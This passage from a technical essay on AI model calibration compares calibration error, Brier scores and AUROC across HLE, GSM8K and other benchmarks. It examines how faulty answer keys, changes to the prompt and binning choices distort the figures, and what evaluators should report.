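Han and colleagues then gave the same four models GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all of them could solve almost perfectly. A model that is well calibrated should be confident there. This table shows the errors on both tests, together with the GSM8K error after a change to the prompt:

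| Model | HLE error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | GSM8K error | Error with changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 96.2 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| o1 | 83 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

o3 goes from the lowest error to the highest. Accuracy can't be the reason, because the four models are within a percentage point of each other on GSM8K. On HLE, where most answers are wrong, a lower average confidence reduces the error, and on GSM8K it raises it.

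The calibration errors of 4 for o1 and o3-mini are weak evidence of how well these models judge their answers. Both gave nearly every answer a confidence of 100%, so their calibration error was the share of answers marked wrong. Han and colleagues attribute the last few points of accuracy that the models missed to mistakes in the reference answers or by the judge. If so, most of this calibration error comes from the test itself.

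Which model is better calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard questions depends on the proportion of each. If the evaluator keeps the two tests in separate bins, the squared RMS error of the mixture is the weighted average of the two tests' squared errors. By the published figures, o3 then has a lower error than o1 once about 9% of the questions resemble HLE, and a lower error than o4-mini once about 21% do. For a user who asks mostly simple questions, o4-mini would be the better choice.

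With the changed prompt, Han and colleagues asked models to explain their confidence scores as well as their answers, hoping to learn why o3 sometimes gave low confidence to easy answers. o3 didn't explain its scores, but most of its scores below 50% disappeared. Its mean confidence rose from 84% to 90%, and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. The other models' calibration errors hardly changed.

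A few words in a prompt thus removed more than half of o3's error without making it more accurate. The ranking survived, but the distance between o3 and o1 shrank from 20 points to five. (The published accuracy for o1 with this prompt is 93.3%, which would put the minimum error at about 6.7 rather than 4. Han and colleagues state that the prompt didn't affect accuracy, so the 93.3 may be a misprint.)

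All four models had lower average confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, so their confidence does respond to difficulty. But average confidence fell by only seven points for o1 and four for o3-mini, while accuracy fell by more than 80 points for both.

### Wrong answer keys

When the reference answer is wrong, the judge marks a right answer as an error, which makes a confident model look overconfident. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of HLE's answers. According to an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions without images may be wrong. HLE's organisers partly replicated this finding.

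The damage grows with a model's accuracy. Let r be the share of questions with a wrong key, and suppose the model is as likely to be right on these questions as on the others. If we ignore the rare case in which a wrong answer matches a wrong key, measured accuracy is a(1 − r), and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by r × a. With 15% wrong keys:

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Mean confidence | True gap | Measured gap |
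|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and overconfident | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.815 |
| Strong and overconfident | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Strong and calibrated | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 |

Wrong answer keys hardly affected the comparison when every model scored below 10%, but they matter much more for models that get half of the questions right. They can reverse a ranking. A model with a true accuracy of 0.60 that always states 0.51 confidence would appear perfectly calibrated here, and the truly calibrated model would have a higher calibration error.

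The effect on a real model can be large. After researchers repaired faulty questions and answers in HLE, the calibration error of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the revised questions fell from 74 to 45. If the model's confidence stayed about the same and it was overconfident throughout, its measured accuracy must have risen by nearly 30 points. These questions had known faults, so the fall on the whole test would be smaller. An error of 45 is still high, which suggests that the faults caused only part of the model's measured overconfidence.

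The Center for AI Safety maintains a corrected version of HLE called HLE-Rolling, with a release dated September 17, 2026. According to Scale Labs, its maintainers have spent a year revising questions with help from outside experts and have replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. The corrections should lower a confident model's measured calibration error, while the harder questions may raise it. A change in calibration error between HLE and HLE-Rolling would therefore be hard to attribute to the corrections, the harder questions, or the model.

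### Calibration error as a measure of hallucination

Scale Labs describes the early results, with calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%, as strong evidence that all the tested models made up answers. Kalai and colleagues, whose theory of hallucination uses the much weaker measure δ, object to treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. They first give two extreme cases. A model that always gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that always gives the right answer with 0% confidence has an error of 100%, even though it never hallucinates.

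These cases are unrealistic, but they show that you can't tell from the number alone how often a model makes things up. The early results give two numbers, though, and together with mean confidence they support a stronger conclusion. On HLE, o1 had a mean confidence of about 93%, and only 8% of its answers were right. If a share s of its answers had a confidence above 50%, the mean could be at most s + 0.5(1 − s), so s was at least 0.85, even allowing for rounding. Even if all the right answers were in that share, at least 77% of o1's answers were wrong and had a confidence above 50%.

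That is a meaningful finding about false claims, and it follows from accuracy and mean confidence, without using the calibration error. The same argument shows almost nothing about o3's false claims. Its mean confidence of 55% guarantees only that about a tenth of its answers had a confidence above 50%, and all of those could have been among the 20% it got right.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that in many applications a model should withhold a doubtful answer instead of giving it with low confidence. HLE's scoring rule discourages withholding. If a model replies that it doesn't know and gives no confidence, the judge records a wrong answer with 100% confidence. A model that did this on half of the questions and was perfectly calibrated on the others would have an ECE of 0.50 and an RMS error of 0.71. It would look more overconfident than o3 did on the published measure.

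### Which differences hold up?

Comparing each published error with two baselines helps separate confidence from accuracy. The encyclopedia article lists the following accuracies and errors, which Scale AI published in February 2026. The last two columns give the baselines, calculated from accuracy alone: the RMS error the model would have had with random confidences, and with 100% confidence on every answer.

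| Model | Accuracy | Published error | Random | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.90 | 50 | 29 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.44 | 46 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.64 | 49 | 34 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 | 39 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.32 | 79 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.68 | 83 | 53 | 94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.52 | 77 | 54 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.40 | 80 | 54 | 96 |

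All eight models had higher error than random confidences would have given. The drop in error from the bottom of the table to the top comes mostly from higher accuracy. Gemini's error is 27 points lower than Mistral's, but Gemini is also 41 points more accurate. Mistral's mean confidence can't have been much above 82%, the sum of its accuracy and its error, whereas Gemini's error is only four points below what it would have been if it had reported 100% confidence every time. Gemini's lower error, 50 against 77, therefore doesn't show that its confidences were more cautious.

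The three-point difference in calibration error between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro doesn't reliably show that Claude is better calibrated. Claude was 2.8 points more accurate, which would lower its error by about that much if the two models were equally confident and both were overconfident throughout. The unexplained shortfall in the 2025 figures is also nearly as large as the three-point difference.

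Claude's error is four points lower than Gemini's, and this lead deserves more weight than its size suggests. Gemini was 11 points more accurate, so with equal confidence it should have had the lower error. Its confidences outweighed that advantage, either because they were higher on average or because they were further from accuracy in some bins than in others. The RMS error doesn't show which of these may have happened.

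For the models from 2025, mean confidence lets us separate the effects of confidence and accuracy more exactly. The gap between the two was 50.3 points smaller for o3 than for o1, with 38 points due to lower confidence and 12.3 to higher accuracy. o3 was therefore much less overconfident than o1 on HLE, and neither errors in the answer key nor the discrepancies in the calculation could plausibly reverse that. But the GSM8K result rules out the claim that o3 was better calibrated in general.

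o3-mini's lower error than o1 has the opposite explanation. Its mean confidence was three points higher than o1's, and its published error was three points lower only because it answered more questions correctly. The two models also faced different sets of questions, since o3-mini can't read images.

On the newer leaderboard, a Scale Labs page with an update note from September 17, 2026, the clearest difference in calibration error is between two models with almost the same accuracy. The second and third most accurate models scored 46.50% and 46.44%, with calibration errors of 20 and 51. The most accurate model scored 54.80%, with an error of 39. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 was fourth with 46.12%, but the page gives no calibration error for it.

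Accuracy can't explain a 31-point difference in calibration error between the models in second and third place. Noise from small bins can't either, because even with only 100 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy would have an expected RMS error of about five points. Missing confidences are also unlikely to be the cause. If the third model had been perfectly calibrated wherever it stated a confidence, it would have had to omit the confidence on about nine answers in ten to reach an error of 51. The prompt may have contributed, but the largest effect Han and colleagues found was 15 points, about half of this difference. Both models were also tested on the same faulty questions, so wrong answer keys would have to affect them very differently to explain the difference.

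The second model's confidences were therefore closer to its actual accuracy on HLE. Its error of 20 is also well below the 29 that random confidences would give. But a model with the same accuracy would also have an error of about 20 if it gave 66% confidence on every question, and an error of 3.5 if it always gave 50%. An evaluator would need a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, to find out whether the second model tends to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

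## Which version suits which use, and what should be reported with it?

The right version of calibration error depends on which probabilities a decision uses. The best-option version suits a system that either gives its top answer or abstains, because that decision depends only on how likely the top answer is to be right. If a system chooses among actions whose mistakes differ in severity, it uses the probability of every option, so the whole-answer-set version is more suitable.

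### Answering or abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 and abstaining earns 0. If the top answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so the system should answer above that cut-off and abstain below it. The cut-off follows from the costs, so nobody has to tune it on test data.

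The earlier four-option model gives its first choice a confidence of 0.91 and is right 70% of the time. It should abstain, because answering earns 4 × 0.70 − 3 = −0.20 per question. Whether a reader reaches that decision depends on which number she has:

| What the reader relies on | Inferred probability | Expected score if answering | Decision | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The confidence alone | 0.91 | 0.64 | Answer | −0.20 |
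| Whole-set ECE of 0.105, mistaken for the best-option gap | 0.805 | 0.22 | Answer | −0.20 |
| Best-option ECE of 0.21 | 0.70 | −0.20 | Abstain | 0 |

Subtracting ECE from the confidence works here only because the model is overconfident and always gives the same confidence. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and it averages over all bins. A model with an ECE of 0.02 could be overconfident by 0.20 on the 10% of its answers just above the cut-off. A reliability diagram shows the accuracy in that range.

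Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers. They describe uncertainty as the guide to abstaining and using tools. Under the scoring rule above, a top answer that is right 70% of the time scores −0.20 whether the remaining probability belongs to one alternative or is split among three, so the spread makes no difference. The spread can matter if the system can also do something else, such as look something up, because one strong alternative may be easier to check than many weak ones.

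Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cut-off t in the prompt, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and no points for "I don't know". They list a penalty of 2 for a cut-off of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. An evaluator can then compare accuracy and error rates at several cut-offs without asking the model for a probability.

Current models seem to respond poorly to such penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a wrong answer would cost between 0.1 and 100 points, and the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then applied the right cut-off to each model's stated confidence themselves. These are four of the ten results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled to the size of the penalty:

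| Model | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with the cut-off applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The improvement is doubtful evidence that the stated confidences are often useful, although Wang, Zhou and colleagues read it that way. All ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering, so most of the gain could come from answering less often.

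ECE was also a poor guide to the score. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini did equally well with the cut-off applied, although their ECEs differ by 0.34. With a penalty of 10 or more, the cut-off is at least 10/11, or about 0.91, so only answers with confidence above that affect the score.

### When a less likely option decides the action

Doctors use the ADNEX model to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before they operate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that advanced surgery is commonly recommended when this probability is at least 10%. This cut-off implies that advanced surgery benefits a patient with cancer nine times as much as it harms a patient without cancer.

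Suppose a model gives a patient a probability of 0.70 for a benign cyst, 0.18 for an infection and 0.12 for cancer. Conservative surgery costs 9 units if she has cancer, and advanced surgery costs 1 unit if she doesn't. The expected cost is 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 for conservative surgery and 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 for advanced surgery. Advanced surgery is therefore better, although cancer is the least likely diagnosis. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, give the general rule:

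$$d^*=\arg\min_d\sum_{i=1}^{K}C(i,d)\,p_i$$

C(i, d) is the loss from action d when option i is true, and p_i is the probability of option i. The rule uses all K probabilities.

Suppose that, of the patients who get this prediction, 70% have a cyst, 25% an infection and 5% cancer. The expected loss would then be 0.45 for conservative surgery and 0.95 for advanced surgery, but the model's probabilities favour advanced surgery. Best-option ECE is zero because the 0.70 is accurate. Whole-set ECE with ten equal-width bins is also zero, because the predictions of 0.18 for infection and 0.12 for cancer share a bin and their errors cancel. Class-wise ECE checks each diagnosis separately and gives 0.047. The class-wise version is safer than the pooled one when the options have different consequences.

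Clinicians from different countries put the cut-off for ADNEX anywhere from 5% to 40%, so calibration matters across that whole range.

If the user receives a shortlist, the relevant probability is that at least one answer on it is right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports a "set ECE" for this, alongside best-option ECE and ECE over all the listed answers. If a question has one right answer and the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the set's confidence is their sum, 0.8. The evaluator compares this with how often lists with similar confidence contain the right answer.

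Some uses don't require calibrated probabilities. If a newsroom can recheck only a tenth of a model's outputs, only the ranking of those outputs by confidence matters, and AUROC is the relevant measure. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* with models that judge whether a news article is positive, neutral or negative about a named person or organisation. On one Slovenian collection, 42% of the least confident tenth of predictions were wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions.

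Finding errors didn't guarantee better results. Fixing all the errors in that tenth would have raised the average F1 over the three classes by 9.14 points, but the best second model tested raised it by only 0.90, with an interval that included zero. The second models corrected some wrong predictions but also replaced some right ones with wrong ones.

### Splitting the Brier score

An evaluator can split the Brier score to separate calibration from discrimination. Let w_m be the share of answers in group m, all with confidence c_m, let a_m be that group's accuracy and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

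$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_m w_m(c_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_m w_m(a_m-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between confidence levels, and higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

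For the invented model with 100 answers from the first section, if every answer has its bin's mean confidence:

| Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0010 | 0.0058 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0000 | 0.0039 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0068 | 0.0005 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.0160 | 0.0102 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.54 | **0.0238** | **0.0204** |

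The uncertainty term is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484, so the Brier score is 0.0238 − 0.0204 + 0.2484 = 0.2518. A forecaster who always stated 0.54 would score 0.2484, which is slightly better. If the model's four confidences are changed to match its accuracies, the calibration term becomes zero and the score falls to 0.2280. The recalibrated model and the constant forecaster both have an ECE of zero, but the model correctly gets the better Brier score.

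A model can't expect to improve its Brier score by misreporting. If it believes that an answer is right with probability p but reports q, the score it should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The last term is smallest when q equals p. For p = 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

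ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and on a finite test it can give a better score to less informative confidences. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads 1,000 answers evenly over ten bins centred on 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Its expected ECE is about 0.03 from chance alone. If it reported 0.50 for every answer instead, its expected ECE would fall to about 0.013, although its expected Brier score would worsen from about 0.17 to 0.25.

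The Brier score's weakness as a calibration measure is that its uncertainty term depends on accuracy. Two models that always state their overall accuracy as their confidence are perfectly calibrated, but if one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A model that is right only 10% of the time and always states 0.10 also scores 0.09.

### A case where ECE and the Brier score disagree

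Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on translated MMLU questions in 15 languages, with 1,000 questions in each. Chinese had the worst ECE of all and the second-best Brier score among the 14 languages other than English. The table adds the Brier score that a forecaster would get by always stating the model's accuracy in that language:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecaster | AUROC |
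|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.231 | 0.419 | 0.196 | 0.178 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.513 | 0.139 | 0.228 | 0.250 | 0.71 |
| English | 0.612 | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.237 | 0.80 |

The Chinese Brier score is low because the model was usually wrong and usually gave a low confidence. The model did worse than the constant forecaster in Chinese and better in French, although its French Brier score is higher. The AUROCs also show that its confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well in French but hardly at all in Chinese.

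Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation and conclude that nobody should interpret calibration measures for a language in which accuracy is at or below chance. But the reported Chinese ECE of 0.419 can't be right if bins are weighted by size. The model's accuracy in Chinese was 0.231, and its mean confidence was 0.222 when it was right and 0.236 when it was wrong. The average distance between confidence and outcome was therefore 0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236, or about 0.36. Grouping answers into bins can't increase this average, so the ECE can be at most about 0.36.

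One possible explanation is that the calculation gave every bin equal weight. The same study reports an ECE of 0.497 and a Brier score of 0.117 for a Mistral model in Bengali, where it got one question in 1,000 right. A model that is almost always wrong would get about 0.5 from an equally weighted average over ten bins. With the reported Brier score, a properly weighted ECE could not be above 0.34, because ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score.

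The definition of confidence is also in doubt. The study describes it as the highest of four probabilities that sum to one, which can't be below 0.25, yet mean confidence in Chinese was 0.232. Readers can spot these problems only because the study reported mean confidence alongside accuracy.

In another result from the study, the metrics disagree for a clearer reason. The researchers took confidence from the model's inner layers and recalibrated it with either isotonic regression or temperature scaling. Isotonic regression gave a lower ECE (0.031 against 0.043) but a worse Brier score (0.205 against 0.197). It also lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.69. Isotonic regression often assigns the same confidence to a range of answers, which can improve the average match between confidence and accuracy while discarding information about which answers are more likely to be correct.

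### What a comparison should state

A reader needs the following to interpret a calibration error or compare it with another:

- The source of the confidence, such as letter probabilities, a stated number or agreement among samples, together with the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all ignore how results vary with wording, so it helps to test several phrasings.
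- The options scored. This applies to the Brier score too. For the model with 0.91 and 0.03, it is 0.254 on the best option, 0.539 if the evaluator adds up the squared errors of all four options, and 0.135 if she averages them.
- The number and type of bins, how the calculation weights them, and whether it uses absolute or squared gaps.
- Every threshold, its value and how the evaluator set it. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing a decision threshold because it maximises a statistical measure, since such a search ignores the real costs of each kind of error.
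- The number of questions and an interval for the error.
- Accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC. The first two give the minimum possible best-option ECE and the direction of the overall error.
- A reliability diagram with the number of predictions in each bin. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend plotting the distribution of probabilities separately for each outcome.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) is a good example. It specifies 15 equal-width bins and states that its Brier score runs from 0 to 2, with 0.75 for a uniform guess among four options. It also reports the AUROC for predicting correctness from the gap between the top two options. To test temperature scaling, it fits the temperature on a random half of the questions, calculates ECE on the other half and repeats this 20 times.

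The evaluator calculates a 95% interval for the calibration error with a bootstrap. She draws as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She recalculates the error on this sample, repeats the process 500 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. She should draw whole questions, not single options, because the options of a question depend on each other. To compare two models, she should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the difference between their errors.

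Noise biases ECE upward, and bootstrap resampling adds more noise, so a bootstrap interval tends to lie too high. In the multilingual study, Llama's English ECE was 0.046, but its interval ran from 0.039 to 0.088. The Aya model's average ECE in languages other than English was 0.268, near the bottom of its interval of 0.267 to 0.291. Reports should therefore also give a debiased estimate or the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test.

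### Should ECE stay?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every model evaluation should report calibration. Most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so an evaluator only has to record a confidence for each answer and add a column to the results table. They want leaderboards to include that column and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Researchers also rely on a model's confidence when they use it to judge other models, generate training data or choose which examples to label. If nobody measures calibration, developers have little reason to preserve it during training.

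This is a strong case for reporting calibration, but a weaker one for reporting ECE alone. A leaderboard that ranked models by ECE would reward them for giving the same confidence on every question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge this problem, and they propose reporting a calibration score without requiring that it be ECE.

Ferrer and Ramos recommend proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, instead of calibration measures for final evaluations. If one system has a lower calibration error and another a lower error rate, those two figures don't show which system gives better probabilities. They would use calibration measures only during development, to check whether a system needs recalibrating, and for that they prefer "calibration loss", the amount by which recalibration improves the proper score. For the invented model, this is 0.2518 − 0.2280 = 0.0238, or about 9% of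 its Brier score.

Their argument is convincing for choosing between systems whose outputs a developer can still adjust, but less so for people who have to use a model's confidence as it stands. The model that gives 0.91 and is right 70% of the time has a best-option Brier score of 0.254, almost the same as the 0.250 for a model that always gives 0.50 and is right half the time. But in the abstention example, a user who trusts the first model loses 0.20 per question, while a user who trusts the second abstains and loses nothing.

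A third approach measures miscalibration by the payoff people lose when they trust imperfect predictions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this is a natural measure because anyone who wants the highest expected payoff can safely treat perfectly calibrated predictions as true probabilities, whatever the decision.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example where this differs from ECE. Half of a forecaster's predictions give a 0.4 chance of rain, and it rains 20% of the time. The other half give 0.6, and it rains 80% of the time. ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change her decisions. In the abstention example, however, a model with these confidences would abstain at 0.6, although answering would earn 4 × 0.80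 − 3 = 0.20 points on average.

Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2\le\text{CDL}\le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

If the ECE is 0.01, trusting the predictions therefore loses at most 0.02 on that scale, whatever the decision. If the ECE is 0.2, the worst-case loss can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.4. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise describes ECE as only a loose upper limit on the loss. A low ECE is thus more informative than a high one, provided it is the true error and not an estimate that is low because gaps cancelled inside wide bins.

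A measure that protects every decision-maker is useful only if evaluators can estimate it from a test of realistic size. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces what it describes as the first measure to meet both requirements, with estimates that converge at nearly the best possible rate as the sample grows.

When the costs are known, an evaluator can calculate the score directly instead of using the worst case. Medical researchers do this with net benefit, the share of true positives minus the share of false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting it. If "positive" means the system answers, net benefit is the score from the abstention example. Plotting it against t shows which users a model would help or harm. For the model with a confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.70, the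 score is 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5, zero at 0.7, −0.20 at 0.75 and −2.0 at 0.9. Above 0.91 the model abstains and scores zero, so its overconfidence harms only users whose thresholds lie between 0.70 and 0.91.
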